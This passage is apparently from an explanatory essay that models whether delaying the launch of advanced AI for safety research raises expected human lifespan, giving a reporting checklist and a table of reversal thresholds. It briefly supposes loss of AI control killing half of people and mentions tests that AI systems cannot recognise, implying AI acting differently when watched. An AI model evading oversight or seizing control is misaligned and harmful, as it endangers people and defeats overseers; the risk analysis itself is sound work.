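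A year's delay would be worthwhile in terms of lifespan even if its benefit were a tenth as large. If losing control of AI killed half of all people, cutting that risk from 75% to 8% would cut the expected share killed from about 38% to 4%, while fewer than 1% of people die of all causes in a year. The conclusion would fail if safety research barely worked, and it would weaken if safety knowledge didn't carry over to stronger models. If half of that knowledge were lost, the plan would need research to be more productive than assumed. Gan describes the example's numbers as judgments, not estimates, and the model assumes that regulators can measure the risk and that companies obey.

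### What an estimate should report

Someone who publishes an estimate of AI's effect on lifespan should give readers enough information to check whether the conclusion survives other reasonable guesses. A good report includes:

1. the decision, the baseline and the people whose years it counts
2. a range for each important input, with a note of whether it comes from measurements, a survey or the modeller's own guess
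3. the chance of each main outcome as well as the average
4. the value at which each input would reverse the conclusion
5. results in which the gain and the risk rise together
6. the decision rule, and whether other rules agree with it
7. the evidence that would change each input, and when it might arrive.

The next table uses real death rates to apply the fourth and seventh items to a choice between launching now and waiting ten years. In the main case, waiting gives about 1,210 expected years of life, compared with 1,120 for launching now.

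| Input | Main case | Launching now is better if | Evidence that could change the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of launching today | 20% | It is below 11% | Tests that AI systems can't recognise |
| Yearly fall in risk | 10% | It is below about 4% | Repeated measurements of whether safety methods still work on stronger models |
| Share of people who die during the wait | 8% | It is above 15% | Life tables, which already settle it unless a war or pandemic intervenes |
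| Life after a success | 1,400 years | No value reverses the result, even a gain of only 20 years | Human trials of treatments for ageing |

Experts' estimates fall on both sides of the thresholds in the first two rows, so better evidence about those two quantities would help most with this choice. Learning whether AI can stop ageing would change the estimate of expected lifespan by more than a thousand years but wouldn't change the decision. That question matters much more when the choice is between launching now and never launching. In that case, at a 20% risk, launching raises expected lifespan only if success would add more than about 11 years.
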